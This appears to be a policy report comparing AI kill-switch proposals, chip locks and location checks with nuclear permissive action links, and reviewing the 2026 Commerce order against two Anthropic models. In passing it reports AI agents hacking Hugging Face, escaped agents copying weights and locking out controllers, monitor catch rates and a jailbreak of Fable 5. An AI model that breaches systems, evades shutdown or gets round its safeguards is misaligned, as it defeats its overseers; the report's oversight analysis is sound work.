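| How long each permission lasts | Longest a chip can run after the key-holder stops renewing | Share of chips that a ten-minute failure would stop |
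|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | All |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 17% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.7% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0.02% |

Shortening permissions serves "never" at the expense of "always". Renewing them early eases this conflict when failures are brief. If permissions last an hour and chips renew them every half-hour, a ten-minute failure of the renewal system stops no chips, and the key-holder can still stop them all within an hour by refusing renewal. A failure that outlasted the permissions would stop every chip, so an enemy could shut down a country's AI by attacking that one system, much as it could attack a single headquarters that held all the nuclear codes.

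Many proposals for chips are less ambitious and would only check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the time this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives after *t* seconds must come from a chip no further away than

distance = speed of light × *t* ÷ 2.

A round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret signing key and use it on a machine near the server.

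The Chip Security Act relies on this kind of check. Under the bill as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, advanced chips subject to export controls would need a way to verify their location before they could be exported. Companies would have to tell the Department of Commerce if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. The bill aims to expose smuggling, especially to China, and the location check would not switch off the chips.

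The bill puts the control on chips exported to other countries but not on those in American data centres, a distinction much like the one Holifield and Lemnitzer made in 1962. That makes sense if the danger is foreign possession, but the bill does nothing about an American company losing control of its own model.

Chip locks also take time to spread because they work best when engineers design them into new hardware. Older chips would keep running without locks until their owners replaced the chips. Taylor reported the same problem with Livermore's advanced nuclear lock, which engineers could not add to existing weapons.

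### Why there is no single switch

The lock on a nuclear weapon is in the same place as the weapon, whereas an AI system is spread across chips, data centres, networks and software, often with different owners. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), 2026) sorts the possible controls by the level at which they act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people technically able to carry out a shutdown, who may not be the people who developed the AI.

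Actions at each level can also be narrow or broad. On a network, an engineer can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, a technician can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions are more likely to stop the dangerous system, but they disrupt more uninvolved people.

The right control depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the criminal's address, restrict access through its programming interface, or block the software that lets the model use tools. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, the CSET researchers think it may take several broader measures at once, with more coordination among whoever controls them.

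Suppose an AI agent has broken into another company's computers. If it still runs on a model on the developer's servers, the developer can stop it by cutting off the model. If it has copied the model's weights to rented machines, only the owner of those machines or of the network can act. An order under the Kill Switch Act would go to the developer in both cases, although the developer could do little in the second.

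An official would therefore have to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive action that would end it, reach the person able to carry it out, and check that it had worked. Delivering a PAL code was a different problem, because in 1962 headquarters knew where its weapons were and who held them, and had to get the code to those people. During an AI incident, officials may need more time to identify the right person than to contact them.

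Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. He thinks local action could have dealt with the incidents so far, but that stopping a system everywhere would be "almost impossible". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School adds that the tools depend on companies deciding beforehand how they will respond. Together, these views suggest that a kill switch is most useful early, while one company still controls every copy of the model.

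### Published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download, change and run them. Lieu said in August 2026 that his bill, as written, would not affect these open-weight models. He called them a "difficult problem" because a company can't repair or recall copies of the weights once it has released them.

The bill leaves some room to extend its reach. When updating the definitions, CISA would have to consider how companies make weights available, and Lieu did not rule out bringing open-weight models into an "alert system" later. A large cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model might also meet the bill's conditions, but ordering that company to stop would not shut down copies run by others.

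An approval requirement can control open-weight models only before their weights are published, and only if the regulator has authority over the developer. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which American officials were considering whether to restrict in the summer of 2026. After publication, a network block or a data centre shutdown could still stop a particular copy if someone found it.

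Chip locks are the main exception, because they control the machine and not the model. If a data centre's chips needed a signal to keep running, it could not run even a downloaded model without permission. The lock would not stop copies running on older chips, foreign chips without the lock, or ordinary computers powerful enough for a smaller model. The nuclear services never faced a comparable problem, because bombs can't be copied like software.

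### The proposals beside the PAL

The table compares the schemes in the terms used for the nuclear locks. "Lost contact" means the key-holder and the operator can't reach each other. The PAL row assumes a headquarters outside the unit holds the code.

| Control | Operator | Key-holder | Normal state | If contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Missile or air unit | Headquarters with the code | Closed | A locked weapon stays locked |
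| AI Kill Switch Act | Company serving the model | Secretary of Homeland Security | Open | The model runs unless the company stops it |
| California's recommendations | Developer of a large AI system | State of California | Open | The model runs unless the company stops it |
| British amendment (rejected) | Data centre | British government | Open | The data centre keeps running |
| MONITOR Act | Developer of an advanced model | Federal regulator | Closed until approval | A new model stays unreleased, but an approved one keeps running |
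| Keep-alive signal | Data centre using the chips | Authority that sends the signal | Closed without recent permission | Chips stop when their permission expires |
| Chip Security Act, as introduced | Foreign buyer of the chips | None, since the check only reports location | Open | Chips keep running, but their location is unknown |
| Published weights, with no chip lock | Anyone with a copy | None | Open | Nothing changes |

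## What do AI developers and chipmakers say against outside controls?

AI developers fought California's shutdown bill in 2024, but they have said little in public about the stronger kill switches that lawmakers proposed in 2026. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has made the most detailed case against outside controls. It mainly fears that criminals or a hostile government would take control of the switch, a danger the generals hardly mentioned in 1962. Independent critics worry more that an official with legitimate control might order a shutdown by mistake or without good reason.

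### California's shutdown bill of 2024

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". According to *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024), the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 would also have made developers guarantee to a new state body that they would not build models with "a hazardous capability", such as helping to make biological weapons. But developers would have controlled the switch themselves. Under the final text, each developer would have set out in its own safety plan when it would use the switch, which would not have needed to cover copies of the model outside the developer's control.

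In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could slow progress and drive companies out of California. Business Insider India quotes him as saying that AI rules concerning national security are "best managed at the federal level", not through a "patchwork of state laws". Meta warned that the bill might discourage open-source AI by exposing developers to legal liability, and Anthropic also lobbied against it.

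These objections were to the whole bill, and none was about whether a shutdown would work. Wiener replied to Kwon that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. Meta had a stronger point, because a developer cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. The final text dealt with this problem for the shutdown duty, but developers could still have faced claims over harm their models caused.

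The industry was also divided. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass it, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Newsom vetoed it that September. The armed services were more united over PALs, although individual officers such as General Stevenson saw advantages in them.

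### Few companies have taken a side on the 2026 bills

Kwon had asked for federal rules, and in July 2026 members of Congress introduced a shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered requests for comment, according to a news report republished as *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Neither that report nor Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes Google, Meta, Microsoft or a trade association on the bill. The public support came from advocacy groups such as the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head, Brendan Steinhauser, told reporters that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

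A company's silence on the day a bill is introduced is weak evidence of what it thinks. Companies can lobby in private, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which made it an awkward time to attack a shutdown law. The comparison with the military is also uneven, because the Joint Chiefs made their bluntest objections in secret papers that became public much later, while the companies' internal papers are still private.

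AI developers have asked, in general terms, for more government control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in June 2026 that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". By September, technology chiefs were calling for regulation but meeting reluctance in Washington, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Kuang adds that several industry leaders endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The service chiefs of 1961, by contrast, never asked for a lock. But a developer can want a way to slow the industry without agreeing that the Secretary of Homeland Security should be able to use it.

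In California, OpenAI and Anthropic moved from resisting a bill to promoting several. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) describes both as highly involved in pushing bills and ballot initiatives there, often with online safety groups. In November, the state's expert report proposed a shutdown power. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer was encouraged that the report moved the conversation forward on issues like independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost. That comment supports outside inspection, which is much easier for a company to accept than a shutdown power because an inspector cannot turn the model off.

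Lieu has answered the fear of slower progress, which Kwon raised against the California bill. In an interview republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, he compared his own bill to crash testing for cars and said, "We don't slow down how they build their models." This fairly describes the shutdown duty, which applies to systems that companies already offer to others. A company that expected sudden shutdown orders might still delay a risky release, but the bill's supporters would probably welcome that.

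### Switches that the companies control

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes how several companies are building their own emergency stops. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the reasoning an agent writes out as it works and alerts staff if the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The Kill Switch Act would instead leave a system running in cases of doubt until an official made a decision.

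Whoever holds a kill switch must notice an attack before they can use the switch to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company's engineers had already studied that incident, so this is a weaker test than an attack they had never seen. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitors caught only 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them.

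Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires the company's models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, The Next Web reported.

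A model that accepts shutdown would be easier for anyone to stop, including a government. But the code is a company's rule for its own models, and presumably Microsoft or its customer would decide who counts as authorised. OpenAI's brake also leaves the decision with OpenAI. A company's support for such measures is therefore not evidence that it would accept an outside key-holder. The military also had strict internal controls, and in 1962 the Joint Staff cited them to reassure the White House. A company could similarly cite its own switch to argue that the government does not need one.

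### Nvidia and the stolen key

In 2025 Nvidia was under pressure from two governments. A US lawmaker had proposed that AI chips verify their location and face restrictions on starting up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. A Chinese regulator had summoned the company over alleged back doors (hidden ways into a system). David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded that August with a blog post, as MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and should not have them. The denial would have mattered most to buyers in China, while the argument against adding kill switches was relevant mainly to Washington.

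Reber mainly argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He says that good security relies on several layers of protection so that no single fault can shut a system down, and that a switch in every chip would create such a fault. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove the danger, and Reber thinks it would be perverse to start adding flaws on purpose.

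The main technical point here is right. Anyone who can steal or forge the command that disables a chip can use it, and flaws in hardware are hard to fix after it is sold. Supporters of chip locks admit the danger. According to Slashdot's summary, a 2024 proposal would give each chip a licence that a regulator would periodically renew, much like the keep-alive signal. The proposal warned that the mechanism carried risks and that criminals could target a badly built one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" the same year. According to Scribner, CNAS says that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them.

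Reber's history is less convincing. He cites the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government read them when authorized. Each message carried a field that helped the government recover the key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could attach a fake field. The chip checked the field using only a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try fake fields until one passed. The user's messages were then still strongly encrypted, but the government could not read them.

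Blaze's attack therefore let users escape the control rather than letting criminals in. That is closer to what the Sandia engineer John Kane did when he picked an early PAL. Clipper is good evidence that a lock designed in a hurry may fail to restrain the people it is meant to restrain, but weaker evidence that outsiders will seize the key. Still, a central store of keys would certainly have attracted spies.

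Designers can reduce the risk of theft by dividing the key among several holders. The 2024 proposal also suggested requiring several parties to approve risky training runs, and compared this to permissive action links. The same idea works for a kill switch. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one key, and each holder has a 1% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats each theft or absence as independent.

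| Keys needed to stop the chips | Chance that a thief can stop them | Chance that officials cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two keys out of three makes both failures about 33 times less likely than requiring a single key. The benefit disappears if one flaw lets an attacker forge all three keys, which is a good reason to let outside experts attack the design before anyone builds it into millions of chips. A lock required by public law need not be secret, so Nvidia's warning about a "secret backdoor" does not rule this out.

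Nvidia's other main argument is about consent. The company supports software that owners choose to use, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Voluntary software is clearly better for honest customers, but location checks are meant to catch people who bought chips illegally. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. It could help an honest company find chips diverted from it, but would do little about buyers who want to hide their chips, since they would not agree to install it.

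The security argument is also much weaker against a check that only reports location. An attacker who broke it might learn where a chip was or fake its location, but could not turn the chip off. Nvidia's post groups "kill switches and built-in backdoors" together, while the Chip Security Act, as Senator Cotton introduced it, would have required only location verification.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has conceded that the problem behind these proposals is real. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. His answer did not withdraw the 2025 case against kill switches, and the remedy he offered was one that Nvidia would run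 itself. The senators seemed unlikely to settle for that. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Who decides, and when?

Critics outside the industry have focused on who would give the order. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. They describe the demand for switches as arising amid public alarm, citing a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity and half wanted development paused. Frightened voters might press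 an official to act before the facts were clear.

The AI Kill Switch Act is strongest on who could order a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide after consulting the director of national intelligence and the Commerce secretary, according to a Politico report republished as *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). But neither of the officials consulted could veto the order. The bill is weaker on what an order would shut off, since the dangerous copy of an AI system may be running elsewhere. It is weakest on when an order could be issued, because it defines lost control broadly.

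Alan Rozenshtein makes a similar complaint about a power the government already has. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The Kill Switch Act would set some rules for orders issued under it, including a proportionality test and a route to court, but officials could presumably still use the export law instead.

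Customers abroad also worry that a foreign government would hold the key. After the White House abruptly restricted new models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to the Politico report. Allied air forces were in a comparable position in 1962, when their aircraft carried American bombs and Americans held the codes. But those air forces were part of an alliance that planned for war together, while a hospital in another country that rents an American model has no such relationship with Washington.

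Better hardware would not answer this objection, but lawmakers could address it by narrowing the triggers, requiring a second official to agree, or having a judge review an order within hours. Each safeguard would slow the response to a real emergency, so the choice resembles the one between holding a PAL code at a distant headquarters and giving it to the custodian.

### Stopping the wrong system, or failing to stop the right one

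Lemnitzer feared that a lock would leave American forces disarmed when they needed their weapons. Nvidia makes a similar argument about its chips, which are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and other machines. A remote command that stopped those machines could kill people. This is a good reason not to put a kill switch in every chip. But Nvidia's list also includes game consoles and casino machines, which do not need the chips that run the most advanced models, and lawmakers could limit a rule to large data centres.

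A broad shutdown would hurt uninvolved customers. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that emergency shutdown is standard in refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Nvidia's heading "Hard-Coded, Single-Point Controls Are Always a Bad Idea" is therefore too sweeping if it is meant to cover every kind of emergency stop. But a refinery's system responds to conditions in that plant, while an official in Washington would know less about what else depended on an AI model. That is a reason to have backups and to use narrow orders that stop one account or ability.

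Critics also doubt that a switch would stop a dangerous AI. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue system that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. A shutdown command that depended on those passwords would not work, so somebody would have to act from outside the system, perhaps by cutting off its electricity.

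Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system at short notice. Officials might not know where the system was running. Even if they did, data centres have backup power, which kept some running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to seek a shutdown through the courts. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out.

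These are good reasons not to rely on a kill switch, but they don't justify going without one. A switch that works only while the developer still controls the system would be useful during that time. Regular drills would show how long a shutdown takes and what else it breaks, and California's plan to make developers demonstrate their switches is a step towards such drills.

### Rivals beyond the key-holder's reach

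One objection to outside controls is that locking one country's AI leaves other countries' AI unlocked. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports this argument from Britain, where the government rejected a kill switch in September. The most capable models come from the United States, so a British switch would leave most of the danger in place, except where those models ran in British data centres. American companies can make the same argument about China, because the Kill Switch Act would leave out open-weight models, and many of the strongest of those are Chinese.

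The factual claim is correct, and CNAS accepts it for chips. Its licences would work everywhere only if countries with access to the technology coordinated to put them on all cutting-edge AI chips. Whether the claim is a good reason to reject a national control depends on the danger. A domestic switch can't stop a foreign rival from building a dangerous system, but if an American company's agents are breaking into American computers, as OpenAI's did, it could stop them whatever China does.

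### The objections beside the military's

| Objection | Military version | AI version | Does the claim hold? | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at a critical moment | The code never arrives and the weapon stays locked | A shutdown stops vital services, or fails to stop the dangerous system | Yes, for broad shutdowns and for agents that have escaped | Narrow orders, backups and drills |
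| Mistaken or hostile key-holder | Rarely stated | An official acts too early, too broadly or for political reasons | Yes, where the triggers are vague | Clear triggers, a second approval and fast review |
| New security holes | Little said | Attackers take over the switch | Yes, for remote shutdown in hardware, but much less for a location check | Divided keys and outside testing |
| Lost independence | The lock bypasses the chain of command | The owner loses control over a chip it has bought | Yes, because this is the purpose of the control | Letting the operator act first |
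| Rivals unaffected | Not a recorded complaint | Foreign and open-weight models stay free | Yes, but it matters only for some dangers | Agreements between countries |

The military had less reason to fear new security holes because a PAL was attached to a guarded weapon. A thief with a stolen code still had to reach the weapon to misuse it. A remote switch for AI chips would have no such second barrier, so it could be more dangerous than a PAL in this respect. An opinion piece in CyberScoop concludes that Congress should drop the Kill Switch Act and turn to mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. Those measures would make incidents less likely, but would not stop one that had begun. The Act puts its switch in a hosted service, where companies can already cut off users. MuleSoft, which is part of Salesforce, sells a product called "Agent Kill Switch"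 that blocks the credentials an agent needs. The Act would therefore do more to add someone who can order a shutdown than to create a new way for attackers to break in.

**P1, that operators frame their objections as concerns about reliability, is only partly right.** Nvidia fits it fairly well, since its post is mostly about security and only briefly about the owner's right to control a chip. OpenAI and Meta do not fit it, because in 2024 they argued about innovation, legal liability and which level of government should regulate, arguments that a general could hardly have used. Nobody has yet run the hardest test of P1, which is to build a chip lock that independent experts cannot break and then ask Nvidia to accept it.

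**The evidence here gives little support to P2, the prediction that resistance is strongest over the operator's own assets.** The developers whose models the Kill Switch Act would cover have been quiet, while Nvidia has fought hardest over chips that its customers own and run. But Nvidia is a manufacturer, not an operator, so it is closer to Sandia than to Strategic Air Command. If OpenAI or Anthropic backed locks on Chinese models while opposing the Act, that would be much better evidence for P2.

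**P3, that the central fear is an absent or mistaken key-holder, is half right.** The military worried most about an absent key-holder, but that fear hardly comes up here, as expected, because most of the proposals are kill switches. The fear of a mistaken key-holder is strong, but it comes mainly from legal scholars and foreign governments, and Nvidia's car dealer analogy only hints at it. Nvidia's main fear is that someone other than the key-holder would use the key, which almost nothing in the nuclear record predicted.

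## What happened when the US government cut off access to a deployed model?

Most of the objections described so far were to controls that no government had used. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed controls on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them. Anthropic cut off access to both within five hours of receiving the order, publicly disputed the reasons for it, and negotiated. The department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted its remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available to the general public again the next day.

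### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

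Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

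Sources gave conflicting accounts of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic missed that deadline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

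David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's. A source close to the company denied to Axios that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). California's proposed system would let the state step in only after a company refused to contain a model, so under that system the case for the order would depend on whether Anthropic had refused.

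### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. The letter did not order a complete shutdown, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

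The order was written as a usage lock, with no access for foreigners until the key-holder permitted it, but it worked as a kill switch because it stopped models that people were already using. The table shows who could use each model as the dispute went on.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to the evening of 12 June | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| Evening of 12 June to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
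| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Organisations on a government-approved list |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with wider partner access still under discussion |

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One covers exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The department imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell one company that it now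 needs a licence.

It is doubtful that these rules cover the use of a hosted model. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release.

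The department could reply that a rival might distill the model by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the rules still don't count giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export. Rozenshtein, who found the legal framework plausible on its face, also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

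No court settled the question. Anthropic still complied with the order and took both models offline in one evening, because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that it was not willing to risk.

### What was the government worried about?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He did not say which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic understood the real concern to be the jailbreak that Amazon had found.

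Officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Axios reported that they had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that the model was available to a foreign organisation with what the White House called direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that customer's access without any such threat. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that suspicion of Chinese access also contributed to the June order, along with Anthropic's reply that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

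If that reply is accurate, Anthropic was trying to fix one problem while the government was partly worried about another. It may be hard to establish which worry was decisive. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

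### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, said the company was complying but disagreed with the order. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, none could release a new model.

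But the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a transparent and fair process set out in law. It complained that this order met none of those conditions.

Anthropic later tested the claim that the jailbreak was serious. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, asked officials to lift the restrictions.

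This is fairly good evidence that the reported jailbreak was minor. It doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe from worse ones, and Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington on 14 June for talks, which had ended without agreement by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. Contacts continued, however. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this had helped to reduce friction (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but it negotiated over the June order.

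On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

### What Anthropic agreed to

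In his final letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

Anthropic published its own, more detailed version:

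- Government testers would get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
- The company would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It would work with officials and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard.

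Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Lutnick's and Anthropic's accounts also leave unclear how much say the government gained over future releases. Lutnick mentioned releases directly, while Anthropic wrote of early testing and a voluntary standard, and neither described a formal veto. Even after the legal requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which partners could have Mythos 5, so the government kept some influence over access.

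Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also wrongly blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and these went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In terms of the always/never dilemma, Anthropic made Fable 5 somewhat less dependable for customers' legitimate work (the "always" side) to reassure the government about misuse (the "never" side).

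### What customers lost

According to Anthropic, the order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The size of their losses is unknown. The best-documented case is Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software developers work in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because rivals would gain ground it could not win back, according to Business Today (2026). No judge tested this claim. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane.

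Organisations that used the models for cyber defence also lost a tool. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and the think tank CEPA concluded that the order had hurt defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Slower repairs could eventually have exposed an essential service to attack, but that harm would have been less direct than a hospital or power company failing because its model stopped working.

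The June case is a poor test of that second danger because the models had been out for only three days. Most organisations hadn't had time to build them into essential work, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. An order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year might do much more damage.

Anthropic's own losses are also uncertain. In October, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that lifting the controls raised its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value 90 days after a share sale from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are forecasts, not measured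 losses, but they suggest that the order mainly made bad outcomes worse.

### Would a second supplier have helped?

A customer with an account at another developer could have kept working on 13 June. But a second American supplier gave less protection than it seemed to, because the US government could restrict both. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. For a few days, most customers could get neither company's newest model.

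As an invented example, suppose each American supplier has an independent 5% chance of losing its best model in a given year, and there is a 2% chance that the government restricts all of them at once. A customer with one supplier has about a 7% chance of being cut off. A second supplier lowers this to just over 2%, but a third hardly helps, because the shared 2% remains. A customer that can't tolerate an interruption therefore needs a backup that the same government can't switch off, such as an open-weight model on its own computers. An older or weaker model may be enough for routine work, as Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique showed.

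### What the case implies for the predictions

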